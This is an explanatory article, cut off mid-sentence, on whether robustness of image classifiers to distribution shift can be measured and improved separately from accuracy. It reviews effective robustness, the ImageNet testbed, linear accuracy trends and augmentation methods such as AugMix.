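# Whether robustness deserves to be a research target separate from capability

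## What it means to separate robustness from accuracy

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "dragonfly" or "sundial". Researchers train it on a large set of labelled pictures and then score it on new pictures from the same source. The share it gets right is its in-distribution accuracy. Once in use, the classifier will have to label pictures from other cameras and other countries, pictures taken in worse light, and perhaps drawings. Researchers call such a difference between training data and later data a distribution shift, and the share the classifier gets right after the shift is its out-of-distribution accuracy. This is usually lower than its in-distribution accuracy, often much lower, and a model is, loosely speaking, robust if the drop is small.

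Suppose a laboratory replaces its image classifier with one that is more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. In one sense this is progress on robustness, because the new model makes fewer mistakes where the old one failed. But the gain on unfamiliar pictures may have come with the gain on familiar ones, without anyone working on robustness. If that always happens, people who want robust models can work on making models better generally. Otherwise, robustness may need its own researchers and funding.

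### The shifts and the test sets

Most of the evidence comes from one family of test sets built around ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) sorts distribution shifts into two types. Natural shifts use only unmodified images, while synthetic shifts come from altering existing images to test robustness, for instance by adding noise or blur. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce, and the experimenter knows what changed and by how much. Natural shifts are harder to study because nobody can fully say what changed, but they are closer to what a classifier will encounter in use.

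Five test sets, besides ImageNet's own, recur throughout the dispute:

- ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of 10,000 photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered it by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet consists of crowd-sourced photographs with controlled backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes it.
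- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong.
- ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog to ImageNet photographs, each at five severities.
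- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, which Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected precisely because ImageNet's annotators had instructions to leave such things out.

Only ImageNet-C is synthetic. ImageNet-A counts as natural because its pixels are unaltered, although its pictures were selected using a classifier's mistakes, which causes a problem discussed below. People recognize the pictures in these sets much better than classifiers did when the sets appeared. "Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, estimates human accuracy on it at roughly 90%, compared with about 2% for DenseNet-121, a standard classifier of the time. The pictures are therefore recognizable, and a perfect classifier should lose little accuracy on them.

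A robustness intervention is any training method or design change meant to improve performance under shift. The most common kind is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples. Adversarial training also uses altered examples, but the alterations are tiny and chosen to fool the model. Other interventions change the network's architecture, or internal layout.

In this debate, "capability" means general task performance. For image classifiers, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measure it by ImageNet accuracy. Language models have no single equivalent test, so Ren and colleagues build a score from many models' results on 12 benchmarks. They put the benchmarks on the same scale and find the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's value on that combination is its capability score.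 Among the chat models in the study, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in results. To see whether another benchmark measures anything separate, they rank the models by capability and by that benchmark, then compute the correlation between the two rankings. They call this the benchmark's capabilities correlation and treat anything below 40% as low.

### Why the obvious measures fail

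Taori and colleagues start with two hypothetical models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate under shift, but it loses 14 points from its standard score while A loses only five, so Taori and colleagues would like to call A more robust. Accuracy on the standard test is a confounder because B's 76% reflects both whatever robustness it has and its higher accuracy before the shift.

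The drop in accuracy is a poor measure of robustness on its own. *ControlledShifts* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for trajectory prediction, points out that a weak model can lose little because it had little accuracy to lose. In the ImageNetV2 results from Recht and colleagues, Fisher vectors, a method from before the era of deep networks, fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, a loss of 11.0 points. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5 points, and the most accurate model in the study, at 82.9%, lost 10.7. By this measure Fisher vectors are more robust than AlexNet and almost as robust as the best network of 2018, even though they classify far fewer images correctly than either.

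Dividing one accuracy by the other also fails to separate robustness from accuracy. For the same three models, the fraction of accuracy that survives is 0.69, 0.78 and 0.87, so it still rises with accuracy. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, calls this ratio "effective robustness" but warns that it can disagree with the measure Taori and colleagues defined under that name. In Ponnock's experiments, the ratio rises during training while the original measure falls. From here on, "effective robustness" refers only to the original measure.

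### Effective robustness

The original definition compares each model's accuracy on a shifted test set with the accuracy expected there from an ordinary model that does equally well on the standard test. Taori and colleagues take 78 standard models, all trained on the usual ImageNet training set without specifically aiming for robustness. They plot each model's accuracy on the shifted test against its accuracy on the standard one and fit a trend line, whose height at standard accuracy x is β(x). Where the shifted test set covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they compute standard accuracy on the same classes so that the two numbers are comparable.

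The line is straight only after a change of scale. Recht and colleagues had fitted one directly to the percentages for ImageNetV2:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

That works well for good models. For Fisher vectors it gives 18.8%, too low by more than five points, and for any model below about 18% it gives a negative accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore convert every accuracy to its logit, the logarithm of the odds of being right:

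logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The effect is to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a point is harder to gain. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. Going from 80% to 90% multiplies them by 2.25, which is 1.5 squared, so on the new scale it is exactly twice as long a step. The reason for choosing this scale was practical: it gave the best linear fits. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the fitted line out in full:

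logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

Ordinary linear regression supplies the slope w and the offset b, and undoing the logit turns the result back into a percentage. Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of a model f on the standard test and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. The effective robustness of f is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model on the trend line has ρ = 0, however accurate it is. A positive ρ means the model does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

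Calculating ρ for models A and B requires a trend line, which Taori and colleagues don't supply for them. The values in the third column are invented for illustration, using w = 0.72 and b = −0.20. They are plausible, since the line Recht and colleagues fitted to real models gives 68.6% and 79.7% at the same two points.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Trend line (invented) | Shifted accuracy | ρ |
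|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 69% | 75% | +6 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 76% | −4 |

On the shifted pictures, Model A scores six points higher than ordinary models of the same accuracy. Model B scores four points lower than its peers, even though it gets more of the pictures right than A does. These results depend on the line for ordinary models. Had ordinary models scored 74% and 75% at those two points, A and B would each have ρ = +1, even though A's accuracy dropped five points and B's dropped 14. Effective robustness can't be measured from one model alone, because it compares a model with a population of others.

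The measure is reliable only when the line fits the data, and sometimes it doesn't. On ImageNet-A, the points bend sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the model used to pick the pictures, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the line in two pieces. A reviewer of their paper reasonably asked what a user of the method should do if a future dataset also did not follow a single line (NeurIPS, 2020). *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) covers a different kind of test, in which the mix of data sources changes between training and use, and reports that accuracy on the worst-served group before the shift was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy after it. The results also depend on which test is treated as standard. Shi and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and found that the ranking of the two groups reversed when the standard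 test came from the other collection.

### Relative robustness

A high ρ does not make an intervention worth using. If a new training method turned an ordinary model on the invented line, at 90% and 80%, into model A, at 80% and 75%, effective robustness would rise from zero to +6. But the model would get fewer pictures right on both tests, so anyone classifying unfamiliar pictures would be better off with the old one.

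Taori and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had the intervention with the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

In the example, τ is 75 − 80 = −5. This happens in practice. On one test made of video frames, adversarially trained models averaged a ρ of +6.7 points and a τ of −8.5.

A positive τ alone is not enough either. If an ordinary model with 80% standard accuracy and 69% accuracy under shift is replaced by a larger ordinary model at 90% and 80%, τ is +11 but ρ stays at zero. The gain is worth having, but the higher standard accuracy accounts for all of it. A robustness researcher hopes for something more like a move from 80% and 69% to 82% and 75%. On the invented line, a model with 82% standard accuracy would score about 71% under shift. The new model therefore gains 6 points under shift (τ), and scores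 about 4 points higher than its standard accuracy explains (ρ).

Getting both at once is hard. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) applied the two measures to models trained on few examples and found that interventions often lacked one or the other.

### Three questions inside one dispute

People who argue about whether robustness is "separate" from accuracy are often arguing about different things. At least three questions are in play:

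- Can robustness be measured apart from accuracy?
- Can it be raised apart from accuracy?
- Is raising it worth separate money?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. The formula for ρ could be sound even if every model built so far sits on the trend line, in which case researchers would have a good measure of something they don't know how to change. Or a method might raise ρ, but only for paintings and sketches, or at a higher cost than a larger dataset that has the same effect. A funder might then reasonably decline to pay for the method, even though it raises robustness separately from accuracy.

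Finding that robustness doesn't separate from accuracy wouldn't settle whether to fund robustness research either. Taori and colleagues found that few existing interventions helped on natural shifts, and concluded that progress would probably need new algorithmic ideas. That conclusion supports more robustness research, but another reader could take the same failures as a reason to spend the money on data. Ren and colleagues want safety research to aim at what ordinary progress in capability won't deliver anyway, and they mention robustness to distribution shift as a research direction that may not be distinct enough from capability to qualify. By that test, the funding decision depends on how much robustness ordinary capability progress will deliver, which neither ρ nor τ measures.

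### The order of events

The two main papers in the dispute respond to each other. In late 2019, Taori and colleagues posted a draft, *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*, on OpenReview, a public site for conference submissions. It had results on ImageNetV2 and one set of video frames. In June 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues replied with ImageNet-R, three other new datasets and a new augmentation method called DeepAugment, and said their results contradicted the draft.

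The following month, Taori and colleagues released a much larger version built on a testbed of 204 models, all evaluated on the same collection of test sets. They had added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to the testbed to answer the comparisons in the reply. NeurIPS published this version at the end of 2020, and the reply came out at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, in 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore criticising the draft in June 2020, and the testbed paper that most people now cite already includes their data.

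## The view that robustness follows from accuracy, scale and data

On this view, to cope better with unfamiliar pictures, an image classifier should be made more accurate in general, with a bigger model and more varied data. The ImageNetV2 results of 2019 were the first solid evidence for this. Recht and colleagues fitted a line relating models' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on the new photographs. Its slope was 1.11, so a one-point gain on the original set predicted a gain of slightly more than one point on the new photographs. Accuracy on the new photographs rose by 28 points between AlexNet and the best model in the study, even though these networks were designed before ImageNetV2 existed.

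A single test set that copied ImageNet as closely as possible wasn't enough to establish a general rule. It was still unclear whether models designed for robustness would score above the line, and whether accuracy would also follow a line under other shifts. Most of the evidence on both questions comes from two large testbeds, one from 2020 and one from 2021.

### The ImageNet testbed

Taori and colleagues built their testbed mostly from existing models. The 204 models include 78 standard ones, from AlexNet to the much later EfficientNet; 86 with a robustness intervention; and 30 trained on far more data than the usual 1.28 million ImageNet images. (These published counts add up to 194, not 204.) The extra data ranged from additional ImageNet classes to a billion Instagram images.

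The 213 test conditions cover seven natural shifts and many more synthetic ones. The synthetic shifts include 38 kinds of corruption, pictures redrawn in another visual style, and adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes chosen to fool the model. The tests produced about a billion predictions, which Taori and colleagues put at 100 times the size of earlier studies. The size matters because researchers with only a handful of models could not tell whether a model's distance from the trend line was a real departure or ordinary scatter.

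A standard model's ImageNet accuracy predicted its ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly, with a linear fit whose r² rounded to 1.00. The fit on ObjectNet was nearly as good, with an r² of 0.95, which is more surprising because ObjectNet does not imitate ImageNet at all.

Most models with interventions landed on or near the same lines. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, which scores 76% on ImageNet, the main ones above the line had learned from much more data. Taori and colleagues single out these cases:

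| Model | Extra training data | Effective robustness (ρ), in points |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet pictures from 11,000 classes | +2.1 |
| Several ResNeXt models | 1 billion Instagram pictures | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million pictures from Google's JFT collection | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million pictures | −0.23 |

These gains are small. An ordinary model as accurate as the Noisy Student network would have lost 8.6 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and Noisy Student lost 7.5. Noisy Student used a dataset about 300 times the size of ImageNet, and its loss was roughly an eighth smaller than expected.

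The last two rows are hard to explain by the amount of data alone. Both models used the same collection, but only one rose above the line. They also differed in architecture and method, since Noisy Student relies on self-training, in which a model labels pictures itself and then learns from those labels. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may explain why some large datasets help and others don't, but they leave the question open.

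Even so, a defender of the view can accept that the gains from data were small, because work aimed at robustness achieved less. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, 86 models from years of such work did little or no better than their accuracy on unshifted data predicted. Over a similar period, people trying to build better classifiers raised accuracy under shift by tens of percentage points. Some robustness interventions did better on ImageNet-R and two sets of video frames, but those test sets involve different shifts and do not change the result on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

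### From altered images to natural ones

Most robustness research before 2020 used altered images, in the hope that a model that learned to handle noise and blur would also handle new photographs. Taori and colleagues tested this by computing the effective robustness of models with interventions or extra data, both on a synthetic shift and on ImageNetV2. If the hope were right, models with high effective robustness on the synthetic shift would also have high effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

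The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Several models did much better on corrupted images than their accuracy predicted, but no better than predicted on ImageNetV2. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, including brightness changes and Gaussian blur, correlated more strongly with robustness to natural dataset shifts than average robustness across all corruptions did. But models trained on brightness changes or blur still had no substantial effective robustness to the natural shifts, so the association didn't give researchers a method for improving it.

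The low correlations are hard to interpret because hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and a quantity that barely varies is hard to correlate with anything. They do support the more modest conclusion that, in 2020, a high score on corruptions gave little reason to expect a model to beat the trend on ImageNetV2. This was still a problem for the existing research programme, which had largely used such scores to decide which methods worked.

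### The line beyond ImageNet

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how far the pattern extends beyond ImageNet and its relatives. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations on test sets. Several of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Training on it takes little enough compute that one study can include a thousand models. Other experiments use satellite images, photographs from wildlife cameras, and a task in which the model estimates how an object is positioned.

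Miller and colleagues put both accuracies on the probit scale, which uses the normal distribution where the logit uses odds and has much the same effect. These are the fits they obtained:

| Training data | Shifted test | What changes | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | New pictures, similar procedure | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | New pictures, similar procedure | 0.997 | 1,060 |
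| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Pictures taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Pictures from another benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | New pictures, similar procedure | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Later satellite images | Year, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
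| YCB-Objects | Re-rendered objects | Lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | New wildlife cameras | Angle, lighting, background | 0.881 with pretraining, 0.536 without | 66 and 63 |

The satellite result is probably the strongest evidence for the view. Ordinary accuracy closely predicted the score, even though the test set came from a practical application, the images were from later years than the training data, and the score counted only the region where the model did worst. The wildlife camera result is much less convincing, because accuracy left nearly half of the variation unexplained among models trained from scratch (R² = 0.536). Some other shifts showed no usable linear trend.

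Miller and colleagues then varied one factor at a time to see what would move a model off the line. They changed model size, regularization (penalties that discourage overly complicated solutions) and the settings of the optimization algorithm. They evaluated networks after every pass through the training data, so the results included partly trained models. They also trained on random subsets containing between 1% and 80% of CIFAR-10. Each of these changes raised or lowered accuracy, but the models stayed on the same line, with an R² of 0.99. Changing the architecture made no difference either. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and kernel methods, which all predate modern deep learning, followed the same trend as recent networks.

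Earlier theory gave no reason to expect this. The classical results on changing distributions have the form

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where D is the training distribution, D′ is the shifted one, and d measures how far apart they are. Such a bound limits how much accuracy can change, but inside that limit it allows two equally accurate models to behave quite differently after the shift. In most of these experiments they didn't. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for several of the shifts, including CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and the satellite images, the line predicts shifted accuracy to within one percentage point for any model that gets ordinary training on the original data alone. The only substantial violations they knew of came from a trick, replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses, which lowers accuracy on both tests.

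Pretraining, meaning training on another dataset before the main one, sometimes changes the relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on the data for each task. These networks did better on both the familiar and the shifted tests than networks trained from scratch. They stayed on the same line as those networks on the re-collected CIFAR-10 test sets and the satellite images, but followed a different line on the wildlife photographs. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows animals and scenes from many viewpoints, which would help with a camera in a new position, whereas satellite pictures are all taken from directly above. If they are right, outside data raises effective robustness when it contains the kind of variation that the shift brings, and otherwise only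 makes the model more accurate.

A user choosing among several models often can't collect pictures from every place where the model will run. Where the linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift holds, that user can pick the model with the best ordinary accuracy and expect it to be the best after the shift too. Miller and colleagues also separate two things people mean by robustness, high accuracy under shift and a small gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. In the first sense, a new robustness method has to be judged against every other way of building a better classifier.

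### An explanation for the line

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, offers an explanation based on the similarity between models. In Miller and colleagues' summary, the trend is approximately linear if the probability that several models err in particular combinations stays about the same under the shift. Mania and Sra accept that a truly robust model would have to depart from the line formed by earlier models and be almost equally accurate on the original and shifted tests.

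Miller and colleagues offer a different explanation, which starts from a very simple artificial problem. Each example is a point x in d dimensions and belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1. In the training distribution, the points of class y scatter around the centre yμ, with the same spread σ in every direction. The shift changes both the centre and the spread:

μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

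Here α, β and γ are fixed positive numbers, and Δ is a direction chosen at random. The models are linear classifiers, each with a vector of weights θ, and they predict the sign of θᵀx. For such a classifier, the accuracy before the shift is Φ(θᵀμ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Substituting the new centre and spread, and applying the probit function Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies, gives

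Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + (β/γσ) · (θᵀΔ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ that is the same for every classifier, so only the second term can move a classifier off the line. The last factor in the second term is the cosine of the angle between the classifier's weights and the random direction Δ. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so the cosine is close to zero and shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Miller and colleagues simulated the problem with 100,000 dimensions and a slope of 0.7, at which a classifier with 80% accuracy before the shift should get about 72% afterwards, and one with 90% should get about 82%. Their linear classifiers fell on the predicted line, and so did some nonlinear ones that the proof doesn't cover.

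The proof depends on the weights θ being independent of the shift Δ. A training method with no information about the shift can't align the weights with it, so it can only move the model along the line. Data from another source may contain information about Δ, and a model that learns from it could end up above the line. The ImageNet testbed results roughly match this, with interventions on the line and some of the models trained on more data above it.

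It is also the best theoretical argument for the view, but it applies to very few cases. Real images don't form two round clusters, and Miller and colleagues say they were not looking for a general model of real data. Small changes to the setup also undo the result. If the training points spread more widely in some directions than in others, and the shift adds equal noise in all of them, the linear relationship no longer holds and an ordinary regularization penalty becomes an effective robustness intervention.

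### Support from transfer learning and domain generalization

Two other groups, working on different problems, reached compatible results in July 2020. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues at Google were studying transfer learning, in which a model trained on one task adapts to another using a few examples. In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), they evaluated 39 models on 23 measures of robustness and 19 transfer tasks, some of which used medical or satellite images.

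Djolonga and colleagues found that, in their set of models, robustness scores added little information beyond ImageNet accuracy. The models came from 12 families, and the researchers trained a simple statistical classifier to predict a model's family from its ImageNet accuracy, then added robustness scores as inputs. Most of the scores improved the predictions only slightly. Average robustness correlated with success on the transfer tasks at 0.73, but the correlation fell to 0.12 when they subtracted ImageNet accuracy from the robustness score.

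Djolonga and colleagues then varied scale directly, pretraining a large network on subsets of ImageNet-21K, an extended version of ImageNet, and fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Going from 1 million pictures and 112,000 training steps to 13 million pictures and 1.12 million steps cut the error on shifted test sets by 20–30%, with smaller reductions on one of the video sets. Switching from a ResNet-50 to a much larger network cut error by another 5–20%. They concluded that "the effect of scale overshadows all other dimensions" they had examined.

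To find out what the larger models had learned, researchers made 611,608 test images by pasting cut-out objects onto plain backgrounds and varying their position, size and rotation. Larger models and models with more pretraining data were less sensitive to all three. For example, a small object near the edge of the picture reduced their accuracy less.

These results support the "scale and data" part of the view better than the "accuracy" part. Djolonga and colleagues found that scale improved accuracy on shifted data disproportionately while adding only marginally to ImageNet accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary accuracy fully predicts robustness. They didn't compute effective robustness for the scaling experiments, so it's unclear how much of the gain exceeds what the trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy would predict. They also found that testing at a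 better-chosen image resolution, an easy change that needed no new data, substantially raised many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) examined domain generalization, a field that aims to prepare models for unfamiliar data. The training examples come from several known sources, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and the test examples come from a source the model has never seen. Specialized algorithms use the source labels to look for patterns that hold across all of them, while ordinary training ignores the labels, pools all the examples and minimizes the average error.

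Researchers had published many such algorithms, but with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings, so nobody could compare them properly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reimplemented eight of them and ran them alongside ordinary training on seven datasets under the same conditions. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test source and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

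Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the unseen sources, compared with 67.2% for the best specialized algorithm and 65.5% for the worst. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing the settings, and no algorithm beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average under any of them. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. They suspect that most of this improvement came from a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, which are all standard ways to improve ordinary accuracy.

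This is about as direct a test of the view as possible, and the results support it, with two caveats. Ordinary training here already included random crops, flips and colour changes, so the experiment doesn't show that data augmentation is useless for robustness. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz were in fact impressed by augmentation. And on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset in which the link between colour and label changes from source to source, an algorithm called invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% against 58.5% for ordinary training when the experimenters chose its settings using examples from the test source. A real user wouldn't have those examples, and the advantage vanished when the experimenters used the training sources instead.

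### How far the authors went

Together, these papers make a good case that in 2020 and 2021 the reliable way to get higher accuracy on many natural shifts was to build a more accurate model, and that extra data was the most promising way to do better than that. None of the four groups concluded that accuracy, scale and data make separate research on robustness unnecessary, and most took care to avoid that conclusion, though some readers draw it.

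Taori and colleagues pointed out that even 1,000 times more data left most of the accuracy gap in place. They expected diminishing returns from still larger datasets, so they called for new algorithmic ideas and a better understanding of how training data affects robustness. They also worried that people might use their paper to argue for dropping research on corruptions and adversarial examples, and wrote that this was not their intention. Adversarial examples are a security problem whether or not robustness to them predicts robustness to new photographs.

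Harder images don't fully explain the remaining gap. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020) compared models with five people who labeled images from both ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Four of the people were 0.7 to 0.9 points less accurate on ImageNetV2, and the fifth was half a point more accurate. FixRes, a model that scored 95.5% on the original images, lost 5.9 points. Near-equal accuracy on the two sets is therefore possible, but a model that stays on the trend line hasn't achieved it.

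Miller and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether raising in-distribution accuracy is the only way to raise accuracy under shift, "or even the best way". They end their paper by answering questions that colleagues and reviewers had repeatedly asked, including whether researchers should work only on in-distribution performance. They answer no, for three reasons: some shifts show no linear relationship between the two accuracies, new interventions may yet beat the linear trend where there is one, and pretraining looks promising. That people asked so often suggests that the case for working only on in-distribution performance was already circulating in 2021.

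The other two groups were similarly careful. Djolonga and colleagues recommended large-scale pretraining as the most promising short-term approach, but noted that their best models still had substantial gaps and that few people have the curated data and computing power to use it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote that their result doesn't refute earlier work, since some of the competing algorithms might improve with the same modern techniques. They also wondered whether ordinary training was already as good as any method could be on these datasets, or whether it and all the alternatives were equally poor.

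### Where the stronger reading appears

Versions of the stronger reading appear in print, mostly as short summaries of other people's work. In one of the earliest, Djolonga and colleagues write that the testbed study found model size and training-set size to be "the only technique providing a benefit". In that study, Taori and colleagues had credited larger and more diverse data, but only in some cases, and found that a change of architecture added nothing beyond its effect on ordinary accuracy. The summary is fair if "benefit" means higher accuracy under shift, but it omits the distinction the testbed was built to draw, between higher accuracy under shift and gains beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts.

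Opponents also helped to broaden the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues describe earlier work on ImageNetV2 as concluding that methods such as data augmentation don't significantly improve robustness. That conclusion is easier to refute than the finding in the final testbed paper, which concerned particular interventions on particular shifts.

Nicholas Carlini, one of the testbed's authors, came closer to endorsing a version of this view. In the slides for a talk, *Deep Learning*, Carlini (2021) lists ways to get more robustness. The first is to train on more data. The second, repeated as the third and fourth, is to train on the distribution shift one cares about. The list reads like a strong statement of the data-centred view, but Carlini adds on the next slide that this is what makes such shifts hard to solve, presumably because people often don't know in advance which shift they will face.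 In the talk's title, Carlini says that deep learning is still not robust.

Later writers extended the idea to language models and to attacks. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024) summarizes vision research as finding that models become "more robust with model and data scaling". In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI reports that the safety community has often assumed adversarial robustness would come naturally, and disputes the assumption. That assumption goes well beyond the original evidence. Miller and colleagues had said that adversarial shifts don't follow the line, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues, 2025) found that larger language models are not consistently more robust to attack without explicit safety training.

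The stronger reading therefore depends on three inferences that the evidence doesn't support. The first is that interventions in general will fail because those available in 2020 did. The second is that models are accurate under shift if their shifted accuracy can be predicted well, but a line can fit the results perfectly even when every model is several points less accurate than people. The third is that results about natural shifts in photographs apply to other kinds of shift. The first inference is the most defensible, since a long record of failed methods is a reason to expect the next one to fail. That record is weaker evidence where researchers had been tuning their methods to corruptions and attacks, because they had barely begun to aim at natural shifts.

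Ludwig Schmidt, a co-author of both testbed papers, went on to study the data itself. His 2023 talk "A data-centric view on reliable generalization" was about whether better training algorithms or better training data are the more promising way forward, according to the announcement from the Japanese research centre RIKEN-AIP (2023). Schmidt also teaches Stanford's *CS525* (2026), a course on training data, which has a lecture on reliable generalization scheduled in its first week. A researcher who takes this approach accepts most of the evidence for the view and still works on robustness, by trying to find out which data produces it.

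## The view that robustness can be improved independently

Schmidt's approach is to look for better data. Hendrycks and colleagues argued in 2020 for data augmentation, which gets more out of the images a laboratory already has. Their best evidence is a classifier that became much better at recognizing paintings, toys and embroideries while its accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. If that result holds up, researchers can work on robustness directly instead of waiting for it to come with accuracy. But the same methods did little for several other distribution shifts, so Hendrycks and colleagues treat robustness as several properties rather than one.

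### Test sets that separate the causes

The test sets of the time made it hard to tell why a method had worked or failed. The photographs in ImageNetV2 may differ from ImageNet's in time, camera and place all at once. If augmentation doesn't help there, it may be useless, or it may help with a kind of change that ImageNetV2 doesn't contain. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite an estimate that the usual drop of 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2 shrinks to 3.6 after a correction for statistical bias in how its pictures were selected.

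Researchers built four new test sets and used them to compare four kinds of method: larger models, pretraining, data augmentation, and self-attention, which adds layers that help a network relate distant parts of a picture.

ImageNet-R changes the style of the picture. The researchers searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid crowd workers to pick out the matches, and had graduate students check the labels. They chose 200 classes that are easy to tell apart, so a wrong answer is a serious mistake rather than a confusion between two breeds of terrier.

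StreetView StoreFronts contains pictures of shop fronts cropped from Google's street photographs, in 20 classes such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The 200,000 training pictures were all taken in the United States, Canada or Mexico in 2019 with a newer camera system. Four shifted test sets each change only the camera, the year or the location. One has pictures from an older camera, two have pictures from 2017 and 2018, and one has pictures from France. Part of the motivation was a case in Thailand, where a system for detecting diabetic eye disease did worse in clinics than its laboratory results had suggested.

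DeepFashion Remixed does something similar with pictures of clothing. Its 48,000 training images show medium-sized, partly hidden garments from the side or back, without zoom. Each of the eight test sets changes one of these four properties. A picture can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks correct labels above incorrect ones.

Real Blurry Images is a set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr, covering 100 ImageNet classes. It is meant to test whether results on the artificial blur in ImageNet-C predict results on real blur.

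Only the shop-front and clothing shifts isolate a single recorded factor. A toy lighthouse in ImageNet-R differs from a real one in shape, material and background as well as style. But those two shifts don't change the pictures' texture much, while ImageNet-R changes it drastically, and this difference turned out to matter.

### How AugMix and DeepAugment alter the training pictures

Earlier experiments had found that networks trained on images with one kind of noise learn to cope with that noise but still fail on other corruptions. Both of the main methods in this dispute try to avoid this problem by varying the alterations to the training images as much as possible.

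Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build each altered picture from simple operations:

1. Choose between one and three operations at random, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels, and apply them one after another.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original each time, and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend the average with the original picture, again in a random proportion.

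If x is the original, the altered picture is

x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + w₃c₃(x))

where each c is a random chain of operations, the three weights w add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. The blending is there because a long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrecognizable. Mixing several short chains gives variety while keeping the result close to the original.

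AugMix also changes what the classifier learns from the pictures. It makes two altered versions, x′ and x″, and the training procedure minimizes

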